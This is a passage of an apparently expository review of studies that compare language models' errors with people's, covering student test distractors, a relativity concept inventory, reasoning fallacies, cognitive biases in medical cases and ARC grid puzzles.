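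The gap between the two methods is relevant to where the errors come from. If a model had memorised students' wrong answers to these questions, it should give those answers a high probability even when the prompt does not list the options. Text scoring shows only a weak preference for them, but text scores also depend on how common an option's wording is, which may mask a stronger preference.

Liu and colleagues also correlated the models' probabilities for the three distractors with the students' choices. For the five models with 7 billion parameters or more, average correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.37 with letter scoring and from 0.13 to 0.18 with text scoring. Versions further trained to follow instructions generally had higher correlations than those without this training. Liu and colleagues call the letter-scoring correlations moderate and conclude that models probably approach the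 questions differently from students.

They don't report how well one student's errors would match those of the others, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The alignment scores in the table fit well if, on average, the second distractor drew about 65% as many students as the favourite and the third drew about 20% as many. The students' errors would then split roughly 54/35/11 among the three distractors. A student who answered wrongly would have an alignment score of about 0.79, compared with about 0.62 for random guessing. With letter scoring, the models score between 0.73 and 0.80, so when they err, they seem to choose the popular distractors about as often as another student would. This assumes that students' errors split in the typical way on the questions each model missed.

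The same estimate makes the correlations look less weak. Correlating one student's wrong answer with the choices of the whole class would give an average of about 0.37, because a single answer doesn't show how popular the other two distractors are. A model gives a probability to every distractor, so it could in principle do much better than one student, but the models in this study did not.

Larger models' errors matched the students' errors slightly more often. From the smallest Qwen model to the largest, accuracy under letter scoring rose from 44% to 86%, while the share of errors that matched the students' most common wrong answer rose from 52% to 59%. Imitation could explain this, since larger models fit their training text more closely. But a better model also makes fewer random errors, so a higher proportion of its errors are on questions that mislead nearly everyone. Mistakes in the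 answer key would also raise the share of matching errors.

Some of the matching errors may also be convergent. In the 285 reading comprehension questions, for example, a student who misreads a passage is usually misled by something in it, and the same thing can mislead a model. Liu and colleagues do not break down the errors by subject, so it is unclear whether the match is stronger in mathematics and physics, where students' misconceptions are well documented.

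### A physics test that was not online

Tufino and colleagues used a test that the models could not have seen in training, because neither its questions nor its answers had appeared online when they ran their study in December 2025 and January 2026. Researchers at the University of Trento had recently developed the test, called the Classical Relativity Concept Inventory. It has 21 questions about how motion appears to moving observers. Many include hand-drawn pictures.

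They showed each question 30 times to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, all current models at the time. Each model had to describe the picture, work through the physics and then choose an answer, so the researchers could see at what stage an error arose. They compared the results with the answers of 267 first-year physics students. Gemini 3 Flash got 97% right, Gemini 3 Pro 89%, GPT-5.2 73% and the students 62%. Reasoning mode was on for the Gemini models but off for GPT-5.2.

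In question 4, Roberto sits on a bridge and Alice passes on a boat as a drone takes off and flies to the opposite bank. The question asks how fast the drone moves from Alice's point of view. Because the drone flies at right angles to the boat, its speed relative to Alice is greater than its speed relative to Roberto, whatever the speeds of the drone and the boat are. About 84% of the students answered correctly. In all 30 runs, GPT-5.2 answered that it is impossible to tell without knowing the speeds.

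GPT-5.2 had misread the picture. It described the drone as flying partly in the direction of the boat, and its answer would be correct for a drone on such a path. Switching on the reasoning mode barely helped, as GPT-5.2 then got the question right in two runs out of 30 at the medium setting and four at the high one. The students' most common wrong answer was instead that the drone's speed is the same for both observers, so GPT-5.2's answer is a clear case of a model-specific error.

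Tufino and colleagues list the most common wrong answer to each question for each model and for the students. GPT-5.2 made at least one error on 11 of the 21 questions, and its most common wrong answer matched the students' on 4 of those 11, including question 1, which the researchers had reworded. Gemini 3 Pro matched the students on 2 of 5 questions and Gemini 3 Flash on 1 of 4. If each question has three or four wrong options, choosing among them at random would give GPT-5.2 about three matches, so four matches are no evidence that its errors resemble the students'.

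GPT-5.2's four matches were also on questions that it usually got right, and they account for only 16 of its 168 wrong answers. Tufino and colleagues' list does not show which option GPT-5.2 chose in every other wrong answer, but at most 37 of the 168 (22%) can have been the students' most common wrong answer. On the five questions that GPT-5.2 got wrong more than half the time, its most common wrong answer was never the same as the students'.

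Even when a model's most common wrong answer matches the students', the cause may not be a misconception. On question 10, all three models had the same most common wrong answer as the students, but Tufino and colleagues attributed every error the two Gemini models made on it to misreading the picture. The students may have misread it too, which would make this a convergent error.

Tufino and colleagues conclude that models' errors and students' misconceptions arise from different mechanisms. They also report that models concentrate their errors on one distractor while students spread theirs more widely. To support this, they show that the entropy of responses across the 21 questions was significantly lower for every model than for the students (p < 0.005). But they calculated entropy over all responses, including correct ones. A model that answers a question correctly in all 30 runs has zero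 entropy on that question, and Gemini 3 Flash did so on 17 questions. Higher accuracy alone would therefore lower the models' entropy, even if their errors were as spread out as the students'.

The wrong answers alone are mixed evidence. On question 15, GPT-5.2 gave the same wrong answer 28 times, while the students' most common wrong answer accounted for only 38% of their errors. On question 20, GPT-5.2's most common wrong answer accounted for 52% of its errors, and the students' accounted for 89% of theirs. In any case, repeated runs of one model would tend to agree with each other more than different students do.

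### Why the two studies differ

The relativity test has too few questions to contradict Liu and colleagues' findings. If GPT-5.2's most common wrong answer had a 55% chance of matching the students' on each question, which is typical of the models in the larger study, it would still match on four or fewer of 11 questions about one time in six. The five questions that GPT-5.2 usually got wrong are more striking, since at the same 55% the chance that none of the five would match is only about 2%. But striking subsets are easy to find after seeing the results, and these five questions have something else in common.

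On four of the five, GPT-5.2's errors came mainly from misreading the picture. Liu and colleagues gave their models only text, so their models could not make this kind of error. But on question 21, about orbital motion, GPT-5.2 described the picture correctly in all 17 runs that it got wrong, then made a mistake in the physics and gave an answer that students rarely choose.

The models in the relativity study were also stronger, and this affects which errors are left to compare. On questions 9 and 11, about 40% of all the students chose the same wrong answer, yet all three models were right every time. The models did not show these misconceptions, so their remaining errors had other sources. Turning on GPT-5.2's reasoning mode had a similar effect on two questions where it had made physics errors. Accuracy rose from 43% to over 90% on question 21 and from 60% to 100% on question 17, but stayed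 near zero on question 4. The physics errors, which a model could have learned from students' written work, were therefore the first to disappear.

Model strength cannot be the whole explanation either, because the larger models in Liu and colleagues' study matched the students more often. The models in that study also chose an answer immediately, whereas Tufino and colleagues had theirs write out an argument first. Working through a problem may remove the errors that come from picking an option because it looks familiar.

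Prior exposure is the explanation most relevant to copying. Liu and colleagues do not report whether their questions had been online. If they had, the models could have learned students' answers to those exact questions, which was impossible with the relativity test. But a model could still have copied a habit of reasoning when it took the relativity test. The physics is standard textbook material, and a model that had learned a common misconception about relative motion from other questions could apply it to new ones.

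The two studies differ in all of these respects, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. A better experiment would give the same models the relativity questions with each picture replaced by an accurate written description. If the models' errors then shifted to the wrong answers students choose most often, the pictures would have been the main cause of the mismatch. Giving the models an unpublished test without pictures would show whether the match in the larger study depends on the models having already seen the questions.

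### Making students' errors and predicting them

A model may be able to predict students' errors without making them. Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026) tested prediction in *Foundational ASSIST*, using students' recorded answers from an online platform for school mathematics. They showed four models 236 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers, and asked which wrong option students chose most often. Their example is 1/2 + 1/3, with the options 5/6, 2/5 and 1/5. A model that had learned about the usual mistake with fractions should choose 2/5.

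Guessing would identify the students' most common error on 35.8% of the questions, because many of them had few options. Qwen3-Next-80B-Instruct identified it on 47.9%, Llama-3.3-70B on 43.6%, a reasoning version of the Qwen model on 40.2% and GPT-OSS-120B on 35.5%. With 236 questions, luck could easily account for a difference of six percentage points, so only the top two did clearly better than guessing. Some of the target answers were unreliable, because a question needed only ten responses, one of them wrong, to be included. A single student's slip could then count as the most common error.

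The models did worse when Worden and colleagues asked them for the distractor that students chose least often. Only Qwen3-Next-80B-Instruct scored above chance, at 39.7%. The reasoning version scored 20.5%, which is too far below chance to be random guessing, so it must have tended to pick distractors that students find attractive.

Predicting the errors of individual students was harder still. Worden and colleagues gave the models a student's previous answers and asked for the exact answer to the next question. When the student's answer was wrong, the models predicted it between 3.7% and 13.5% of the time. Many of these questions were not multiple choice, so the student could have written anything. Llama-3.3-70B scored lowest, partly because it predicted success in about 87% of the cases where the student failed, which ruled out predicting the student's wrong answer in those cases.

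Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, instead asked models to play students answering 631 mathematics questions from a national assessment of American pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12. Ten models answered each question as a class of pupils with different levels of ability. The simulated classes gave a good indication of which questions were hard. With three of the models combined, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.75 for grade 4, 0.76 for grade 8 and 0.82 for grade 12.

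The simulations were much worse at reproducing students' errors. Depending on the model, the simulated class and the real students had the same most common wrong answer on about 31% to 47% of the questions. Acquaye and colleagues compare this with chance rates of 25% for four-option questions and 20% for five-option questions, but these rates count the correct answer as a possible choice. Among the wrong options alone, the chance rates are 33% and 25%, so the lowest-scoring model may have done no better than guessing. Matches were usually rarest in algebra, where Acquaye and colleagues suggest that students' errors are more varied.

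In these simulations it is hard to separate a model's predictions of pupils' errors from its own errors. Models that were weaker at mathematics tended to give better estimates of difficulty. Llama-3.3-70B, which got 92% of the questions right when answering as itself, was a relatively poor simulator, while the best results came from Gemma models that got 72% to 83% right. Some of the simulated pupils' errors may therefore have been the model's own. Others seem to have come from playing the role of a pupil. One simulated pupil with low ability explained, "I just picked 15 because it seemed like it could fit", which a real pupil might say but which involves no misconception.

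When models answered wrongly in Liu and colleagues' study, they chose the students' most common wrong answer 49% to 59% of the time. In the two prediction studies, models correctly predicted that answer on only 31% to 48% of questions. This does not show that models are better at making students' errors than at predicting them, because the studies used different questions and mostly different models. A model's own errors also come only from questions that were difficult for it, which may be the ones with an especially tempting distractor.

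If the gap persisted for the same models on the same questions, it would suggest that models make students' mistakes but can't identify them as common. The mistakes would then be unlikely to come from text that describes misconceptions, such as advice for teachers. They could still come from examples of students' faulty work, or the models could have arrived at them independently.

### Who wrote the wrong options

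All of these results depend on the test's distractors. On a concept inventory, almost any wrong answer a model picks will match a student's error, so only which distractors it picks most often can be informative.

*Before Words, Beyond Speech* (Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez et al., 2026) provides some evidence on how much it matters who wrote a distractor. Its benchmark tests how well models understand short videos of young children interacting with other people. One type of question asks how a person in the video responded to an action. Each of these questions has a correct answer, one distractor written by a human annotator, and two written by the model Qwen3-VL-32B.

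Seventeen models gave 7,645 wrong answers to 896 of these questions. They chose the one human-written distractor in 22.1% of these errors, compared with the 33.3% expected if they had chosen at random among the distractors. Each model-written distractor accounted for 39.0% on average. The results give little sign that models favour or avoid text from their own family, since the human-written option accounted for 21.0% of errors from Qwen models and 22.9% from the others.

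This does not mean that models avoid human errors. The annotators wrote down a plausible reaction that did not occur in the video, but it might not be a mistake that anyone watching would make. Huynh and colleagues did not record which wrong answers people chose. The model-written distractors may simply have been harder to reject, since Qwen3-VL-32B had the correct answer and frames from the video, and Huynh and colleagues used a method designed to produce challenging options.

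The result does show that the source of the distractors can change which wrong answers a model chooses. Suppose each question on a mathematics test has two distractors that teachers took from students' work and one that a model wrote. If students mostly chose the teachers' distractors and models mostly chose the other, their wrong-answer distributions would differ. On a test with only the teachers' distractors, their distributions might match closely. A comparison between students and models should therefore report who wrote the options, and Liu and colleagues do not.

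This may become more of a problem if test makers adopt Liu and colleagues' suggestion to use small models' errors as a cheap source of distractors. Such a test would include wrong options because models had chosen them, so it could no longer independently check whether models err like students.

A fixed set of options can also hide which error a model made. Question 17 of the relativity test asks about a rigid-rod pendulum in free fall, which moves in a circle at constant speed. In 12 of its 30 runs, GPT-5.2 concluded that the pendulum would move in a straight line, then chose "parabolic motion" as the closest description. Anyone who saw only the chosen options would think GPT-5.2 expected a parabola.

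## Evidence from reasoning problems on which people err predictably

Psychologists have collected many reasoning problems on which most people give the same wrong answer. A researcher can give a model these problems and count how many of its errors match the common human one. If a theory predicts the human mistake, the researcher can also write new problems, which the model cannot have seen in training. The comparison then depends on how accurately the theory predicts people's answers to the new problems.

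*Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, 2023) gives a simple example. You have a hand of cards that contains at least an ace and a queen, or at least a king and a jack. The hand contains an ace. What, if anything, follows? In several studies of such problems, most participants concluded that the hand contains a queen. This doesn't follow, because a hand with an ace, a king, a jack and no queen fits both premises.

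### A theory of which mistakes people make

The Erotetic Theory of Reasoning ("erotetic" means "to do with questions") explains this mistake by supposing that people treat the first premise as a question. Is this an ace-and-queen hand or a king-and-jack hand? They then treat the second premise as the answer. Formally, the theory represents a premise as a set of alternatives, each of which is a list of basic facts. When a new premise arrives, the reasoner counts how many facts each alternative shares with it, and keeps only the alternatives with the highest count:

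{ace + queen, king + jack}, then {ace} → {ace + queen}

The new premise shares one fact with the first alternative and none with the second. The reasoner therefore drops the second, although it is still possible, and keeps only the hand with a queen.

A reasoner can avoid the mistake by first asking whether a king-and-jack hand might also contain an ace. There are then three alternatives:

{ace + queen, ace + king + jack, no ace + king + jack}, then {ace} → {ace + queen, ace + king + jack}

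Each of the first two now shares one fact with the new premise, so both remain and the queen no longer follows. Koralus has proved that a reasoner who raises enough such questions will draw only valid conclusions.

The same shortcut often gives the right answer. From "if there is an ace, there is a king" and "there is an ace", the reasoner drops the alternative in which there is no ace and correctly concludes that there is a king. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica therefore argue that a model could learn the fallacy from text in which nearly all the reasoning is correct. Such a model would have learned the shortcut from people without copying a mistake, so its error would fall between an imitative and a convergent one.

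### Counting the predicted fallacies

In 2023, Koralus and Wang-Maścianica tested three OpenAI models on 61 problems. GPT-3 produced the predicted fallacy on 18% of the problems, GPT-3.5 on 33% and GPT-4 on 34%. GPT-4 also gave more correct answers than GPT-3 (64% against 56%), so predicted fallacies made up a much larger share of its errors. The figures imply a share of about 41% for GPT-3, 63% for GPT-3.5 and 95% for GPT-4, though GPT-4 made only about 22 errors. Many of the problems were well known, and although the researchers reworded some, the models' training data may have included descriptions of the mistakes people make on them.

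Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) avoided this by generating 383 new problems for *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*. Their program started from standard forms of argument and changed them at random, for instance by negating a fact or adding an alternative. It kept only problems for which the theory predicted a single definite conclusion that was invalid. The researchers then gave each problem one of 12 settings, most of them fantastical, such as a laboratory of magical substances.

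In one problem, an astronomer knows that either moon 2 is not visible to the naked eye or it is, and that either asteroid B is visible or moon 2 is. Claude 3.7 Sonnet concluded that moon 2 is visible, as the theory predicts. That does not follow, because the first premise is always true and the second would also be true if only asteroid B were visible.

Richardson and colleagues tested 38 models and calculated for each one

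fallacy rate = (number of predicted fallacies) ÷ (number of logically incorrect answers)

The fallacy rate, the share of wrong answers that were predicted fallacies, tended to be higher for models with higher scores on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between models' answers (rank correlation 0.360, p = 0.0265). It was also correlated with training compute in the 19 models with available estimates (0.489, p = 0.0334). But models with higher leaderboard scores were no more accurate on these problems. On average, models gave a logically correct answer 40.6% of the time, ranging from 18.6% to 91.7%. Leaderboard score also had no significant relationship with predicted fallacies as a share of all answers.

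Richardson and colleagues do not report testing any people on the 383 problems, so "human-like" here means "predicted by the theory". The theory has experimental support on simpler problems. In a problem similar to the card problem above, 60% of respondents drew the predicted conclusion. But the generated problems contain up to 11 basic statements, and some include premises as odd as the one about moon 2. If people's mistakes on these problems differ from the theory's predictions, a model that errs as the theory predicts is not reproducing human errors.

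The study also lacks a chance baseline. In the astronomer's problem, a careless solver might draw any of four invalid conclusions, namely that moon 2 is visible, that moon 2 isn't visible, that asteroid B is visible, or that asteroid B isn't visible. A solver that picked one of these at random would commit the predicted fallacy a quarter of the time. If weaker models more often gave muddled conclusions that couldn't match any predicted fallacy, the fallacy rate would rise with capability even if stronger models had no special tendency towards human mistakes.

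The scoring may partly explain why accuracy showed no link to capability. An answer counted as correct if it followed logically from the premises, so a model could apparently score by repeating a premise or saying that nothing follows. The prompts that Richardson and colleagues print also told the model to answer immediately. The researchers make no claim about what causes the trend, but mention that stronger models may have trained on more of people's faulty reasoning, or that post-training may make models reason more alike.

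### Reversing the premises

The theory predicts that the order of the premises matters, although it makes no difference to what follows logically. If the ace comes first in the card problem, there are not yet any alternatives to drop:

{ace}, then {ace + queen, king + jack} → {ace + queen, ace + king + jack}

The queen does not follow, and in experiments people make the mistake less often when the premises come in this order. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica saw the same effect in GPT-4 on a single pair of problems. Richardson and colleagues reversed the premises for all 38 models. Between 20% and 88% of the fallacies became correct answers, depending on the model, and the reduction in fallacies was statistically significant for 27 models.

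This supports the theory less than it first appears to. In the one reversal that Richardson and colleagues print in full, Gemma 2 9B commits the fallacy when the uninformative premise ("either it is or it isn't") comes second, but not when it comes first. But the theory predicts the fallacy in both orders. In the astronomer's problem, the uninformative premise comes first, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still makes the predicted mistake. The reversed version of Gemma's problem also replaces psychic powers with engineered organisms, so the order was not the only change.

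Some fallacies would also disappear if a model answered the same question twice, because its answers vary between runs. Running the questions again in the original order would show how many, but Richardson and colleagues don't report doing this.

### When most wrong answers are not the human ones

An earlier study reached nearly the opposite conclusion about models' errors. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave seven models 12 tasks from psychology, ten times each, and sorted the answers in two ways, by whether they were correct and by whether they were human-like. The four categories are:

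- correct and human-like, where the answer is right and the reasoning is sound
- correct but not human-like, where the answer is right but the reasoning is faulty
- incorrect and human-like, where the answer shows the bias that the task was designed to reveal
- incorrect and not human-like, which covers every other wrong answer

In one task, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and people are asked which to turn over to check that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, and people usually leave out the 7. A model that left out the 7 would be making a human-like error, but one that turned over K because it took K for a vowel would not.

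The table shows the number of wrong answers that each model gave in its 120 attempts, and how many of these were human-like.

| Model | Wrong answers | Human-like | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79 | 26 | 33% |
| GPT-4 | 23 | 5 | 22% |
| Bard | 49 | 10 | 20% |
| Claude 2 | 41 | 15 | 37% |
| Llama 2 7B | 93 | 20 | 22% |
| Llama 2 13B | 88 | 4 | 5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 46 | 0 | 0% |

Llama 2 70B also gave no answer in 50 attempts, often because it objected to the question. Across all seven models, 80 of 419 wrong answers (19%) were human-like.

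The human-like share of GPT-4's errors is 22% in Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's study and about 95% in Koralus and Wang-Maścianica's, although both sets of problems included a card task like this one. Part of the gap comes from the scoring. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica accepted an answer about probability if the method was right, even when the number was wrong. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi counted such an answer as an error that was not human-like, so arithmetic slips lowered the human-like share only in their study.

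Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also looked at the reasoning behind a wrong answer. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and lets the contestant switch. Switching doubles the chance of winning. Llama 2 7B's final answer was that switching makes no difference, a common answer among people too. But the text just before that answer had the contestant losing by staying and winning by switching, and the researchers classified the answer as not human-like. If they had compared only final answers, they would have counted it as a match.

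The models also differed from people in which versions of a task they solved more often. Three of the tasks had a second version that people solve more often, such as a card task rewritten as a check on postage. The models generally did better on this easier version only for a question about an HIV test, and even there the Llama models were an exception. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that the classic versions may have been in the models' training data. Every model except Claude 2 identified the Monty Hall problem by name at least once.

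### The same everyday problems for people and models

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) wrote 433 short scenarios about everyday events, each with a blank and two options to fill it, and analysed responses to them from 142 people and 46 models. People chose the correct option 71% of the time. Because each scenario has only one wrong option, people and models can be compared only on which scenarios they get wrong.

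The scenarios cover 11 kinds of problem, each with the blank in either the cause or the outcome, which gives 22 groups. Gemma 4 12B, the model that matched people best, was right 61% of the time. Across the 22 groups, the correlation between people's accuracy and the strength of Gemma's preference for the correct option was 0.89. Picking the best of 46 models somewhat inflates this correlation, and averaging over groups hides differences between individual questions. In a second set of scenarios, where only the object changed, the correlation between Gemma and people was 0.40.

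Small changes in wording often led people and models into the same errors. When told that the soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, both correctly answered that the soup gets warmer. When the soup was on the table instead, it should have gotten colder, but both tended to answer that it gets warmer. With coffee on the table, 79% of people answered correctly, but with stew, fewer than 1% did. If only a model had been tested, this might look like token bias, a change in its answers caused by surface words that don't affect the correct answer, but people's answers changed too.

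These errors were not random, since participants in a second group tended to repeat their mistakes when the same question came up again, and even gave reasons for them. Some may have read the scenario differently from the researchers. A reader who assumes that every sentence in a story matters could infer that Ali turned on the stove to heat the stew. A model trained to predict stories might learn the same assumption, and the shared error would then be convergent rather than copied.

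People and models might also do worse on the same questions because the wording is unusual. Studdiford and Lupyan checked this by measuring how common each scenario's three-word sequences are and how improbable the whole scenario is according to GPT-2, a small older model. After they controlled for both, the models' results predicted people's accuracy almost as well as before, so common phrases do not account for the match. But these controls do not rule out copying, because neither measures how often people make these mistakes in the training text.

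Studdiford and Lupyan then examined the models' attention heads, the components that carry information between words. Some heads affected the answer mainly when the object changed (a painting or a mountain), and others mainly when the relation changed (north or south). Switching off the first kind reduced the models' match with people much more than switching off the second. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that models resemble people because they rely on associations with particular content, and that people probably do the same. Switching off the object-sensitive heads also lowered the models' performance more, so general damage may explain part of the lost match. The experiment also does not show whether the models formed these associations from people's mistakes or from ordinary descriptions of objects such as soup and stoves.

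### Why stronger models can look both more and less human

The strongest models in Studdiford and Lupyan's study matched people less well. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%, and they avoided many mistakes that people made. Richardson and colleagues found that more capable models' errors were more often human-like. These findings are compatible because Richardson and colleagues looked only at wrong answers, whereas Studdiford and Lupyan correlated accuracy across all questions.

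Suppose an older model makes 40 errors on 100 problems, 20 of them human-like, and a newer model makes 10 errors, 8 of them human-like. The human-like share of errors rises from 50% to 80%, but the newer model's accuracy follows people's less closely because it correctly answers most of the problems that people get wrong. These numbers are hypothetical, and accuracy did not rise with capability on Richardson and colleagues' problems.

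The number of human-like errors can also rise before it falls. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite an earlier study by Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, who gave OpenAI's models trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. Smaller models mostly gave odd answers, larger ones mostly gave the tempting wrong answer, and GPT-4's answers were overwhelmingly correct.

A strong model may have more difficulty with the questions that people find hard even when it answers them correctly, so comparing accuracy alone would not reveal the resemblance. Studdiford and Lupyan found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer reasoning on questions that people more often got wrong, even after controlling for the type of problem.

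Neither study can show whether both trends hold for the same models on the same problems. Studdiford and Lupyan's questions have only one wrong option, so every error matches the human one. Richardson and colleagues have no data on human accuracy, so they can't compute a correlation with it. Testing both trends together would require responses from both people and current models to problems with several possible wrong answers.

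### Biases that are larger in models than in people

A model's bias can also match people's in direction but differ in size. In *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, Wang and Redelmeier (2024) tested models on medical cases designed to reveal ten known biases. Petrova (2025) describes the method and results in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*. Each case came in two versions with the same clinical facts, one worded to trigger the bias and one worded neutrally. GPT-4 answered both versions in the role of 500 clinicians and showed a strong bias in nine of the ten cases.

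GPT-4 recommended surgery for lung cancer in 75% of its answers when the description of the operation gave survival rates, but in only 12% when it gave the equivalent death rates. That gap is 63 percentage points, compared with 34 among doctors in earlier research on a similar case. The error is changing the recommendation when only the description changes. Because neither recommendation is wrong in itself, we can compare only the direction and size of the shift, not a distribution of wrong answers.

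A model that had copied this bias could show a wider gap than the 34 points or so seen in people, simply because a model's repeated answers usually vary less than the answers of different people. Suppose 67% of doctors recommend surgery under one description and 33% under the other. A model might learn these proportions and then, through further training, come to favour the likelier answer more strongly. If that training squared the odds of recommending surgery, the model would recommend it 80.5% of the time under the first description and 19.5% under the second, a gap of 61 points. A model that had arrived at the bias independently could exaggerate it too, so an exaggerated bias is compatible with either origin.

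Asking GPT-4 to play a role may also have affected the size of the gap, because a model told to answer as a clinician may be predicting what clinicians would do. Changing the imaginary clinician's specialty or experience made little difference, but this does not show how GPT-4 would have answered without a role.

In the other results, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro did not simply reproduce clinicians' biases. Clinicians often neglect how common a disease is when they interpret a positive test, but GPT-4 calculated the probability correctly in about 94% of answers for a common disease and 93% for a rare one. Gemini 1.0 Pro did not show the framing effect in the lung cancer case. In another case, pressure to order a test tends to make clinicians more likely to order it, but Gemini became less likely to do so. Copying a human bias would not by itself produce a shift in the opposite direction,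 so this looks like a model-specific error.

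## Evidence from open-ended answers

A multiple-choice question limits a solver to the mistakes that the test writer thought of, while an open-ended question allows any mistake. On an open-ended version of the relativity test, for example, GPT-5.2 could have answered that the pendulum moves in a straight line, instead of choosing the closest option.

With open-ended answers, researchers have to decide when two wrong answers count as the same. Suppose one pupil adds 1/4 and 1/3 by adding the numerators and the denominators, and gets 2/7. Another does the same but miscounts and gets 2/8. Both have the same misconception, yet an exact comparison would treat their answers as different errors. A looser comparison might group them, but it might also include pupils who reasoned differently.

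### Wrong answers to grid puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, colouring the answer cell by cell.

It can be hard to tell whether an answer is wrong. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reports that models sometimes put brackets around the rows of a grid or separated them with slashes. The standard scoring counted these answers as errors even when the intended grid was correct.

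LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, collected answers from 1,729 people to the 800 public puzzles and compared their wrong grids with those of two systems, one built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other on GPT-4o. Among wrong grids of the right size, the average distance from the correct grid, adjusted for grid size, was 0.19 for people and for both systems. But the average distance between a person's wrong grid and a system's was 0.25, and the researchers concluded that people and machines make substantially different errors.

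That conclusion needs a human comparison, because two people's wrong grids for the same puzzle might also be 0.25 apart, and the study does not report this distance. Its other results show a clearer difference. About 10% of people's wrong grids duplicated a grid shown in the puzzle, compared with 3.5% for the GPT-4o system and 1.6% for the Claude system. People also got the grid size wrong more often.

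Distance between grids is also a poor guide to how people reasoned. Someone who rotates a pattern in the wrong direction may get most of the cells wrong, even though they got only one detail of the rule wrong.

### Rebuilding the rule behind a wrong grid

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, compare rules instead of grids. They assume that a wrong grid often comes from a rule close to the correct one, so they search for a small change to a correct program that would produce it. The method has four steps:

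1. Start with a program that solves the puzzle. The programs use a small language of 160 functions, such as rotating a grid or finding the most common colour, and each line applies one function.
2. Show a Gemini model the puzzle, the correct program and the wrong grid, and ask it to rewrite a few lines so that the program produces that grid. Gemini makes 15 attempts, five each with limits of two, four and eight lines.
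3. Apply each set of edits, delete any lines that no longer affect the output, and run the program on the test grid.
4. Keep the program only if its output matches the wrong grid. For grids of ten or more cells, up to two cells may differ.

Gemini's bad suggestions do little harm, because the last step discards any program that does not reproduce the error. Beforehand, the researchers removed answers that probably did not involve a mistaken rule, such as blank grids, copies of a grid in the puzzle, and grids within two cells of being correct. These made up 18% of people's wrong attempts.

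In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and all the others blue. In the first two of the three examples, the least common shape is also the rightmost, but in the third it is not. People's most common wrong answer was to colour the rightmost shape red.

A correct program finds the shapes, picks the least common one, and colours it red and the rest blue. Gemini changed the program to pick the rightmost shape instead. The edited program produced the participants' wrong answer on the test grid, so the researchers kept it. When they ran it on the three examples, it gave the correct output for the first two but not the third. Participants may therefore have settled on a rule after two examples without checking it against the third.

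The edited program is only one possible explanation of the answer. When the method could reproduce a wrong grid, it typically found two different programs that did so. Suppose a task is to grow single cells into three-by-three squares of a new colour, and a solver leaves the centre cell in its old colour. The solver may have recoloured only the background around the cell, or may have drawn the ring and forgotten to fill the middle, and both mistakes produce the same grid.

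### What people's and models' errors have in common

LeGris and colleagues applied the method to the human answers from *H-ARC* and to answers from two reasoning models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They ran GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of reasoning effort. Each version answered 400 of the puzzles ten times.

The method reproduced 49% of people's remaining errors across all the puzzles, and 52% on the 400 that the models also attempted. It reproduced 51% to 63% of the models'. A Gemini model then sorted the edited programs into seven kinds of error, plus a category for those it could not classify. The most common kind for people and for every model was choosing the wrong attribute, as in the puzzle where people used a shape's position instead of how common it was.

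| Solver | Correct on one attempt | Errors reproduced | Wrong-attribute errors, as a share of those reproduced | How well classifiers separate its errors from people's (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 52% | 45% | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 51% | 64% | 0.58–0.61 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72% | 54% | 62% | 0.57–0.63 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51% | 59% | 49% | 0.68–0.69 |
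| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25% | 63% | 43% | 0.74–0.77 |

The models' wrong-attribute shares come from the 56 puzzles on which people and every version of the models made errors that the method could reproduce. The human share comes from every puzzle, out of the set of 400, on which people made such errors.

The programs that reproduced the errors also tended to be shorter than the correct ones. Because editing shortens programs, the researchers had Gemini edit correct programs in the same way but keep their output correct. Those programs became 5% shorter on average, while the programs that reproduced people's errors on the 400 puzzles were 19% shorter. Programs that reproduced the models' errors also tended to be shorter, most strongly for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort.

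### Guessing whether a person or a model made an error

If people and models make the same kinds of errors, it should be hard to guess whether a person or a model made a particular error. To test this, LeGris and colleagues described each edited program by 160 numbers, one for each function in the language. If an edit replaces a rotation with a reflection, rotation gets −1, reflection gets +1 and the other functions get 0. They trained three types of classifier on these descriptions and tested them on puzzles left out of training.

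Each classifier's score is the probability that, given a human error and a model error on the same puzzle, it ranks the model's error as more likely to be a model's. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. With all the models pooled, the three classifiers scored 0.65 to 0.69. Models added an arithmetic step in 10% to 16% of their errors, compared with about 5% for people. People skipped a single drawing or colouring step in about 12% of their errors, compared with 2% to 9% for models.

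The classifiers could not reliably separate people's errors from those of the two versions that were more accurate than people. This does not show that the errors are the same, because the classifiers had only about 200 errors to learn from for each of these versions, compared with 714 and 991 for the weaker ones, and the descriptions leave out much of what a program does.

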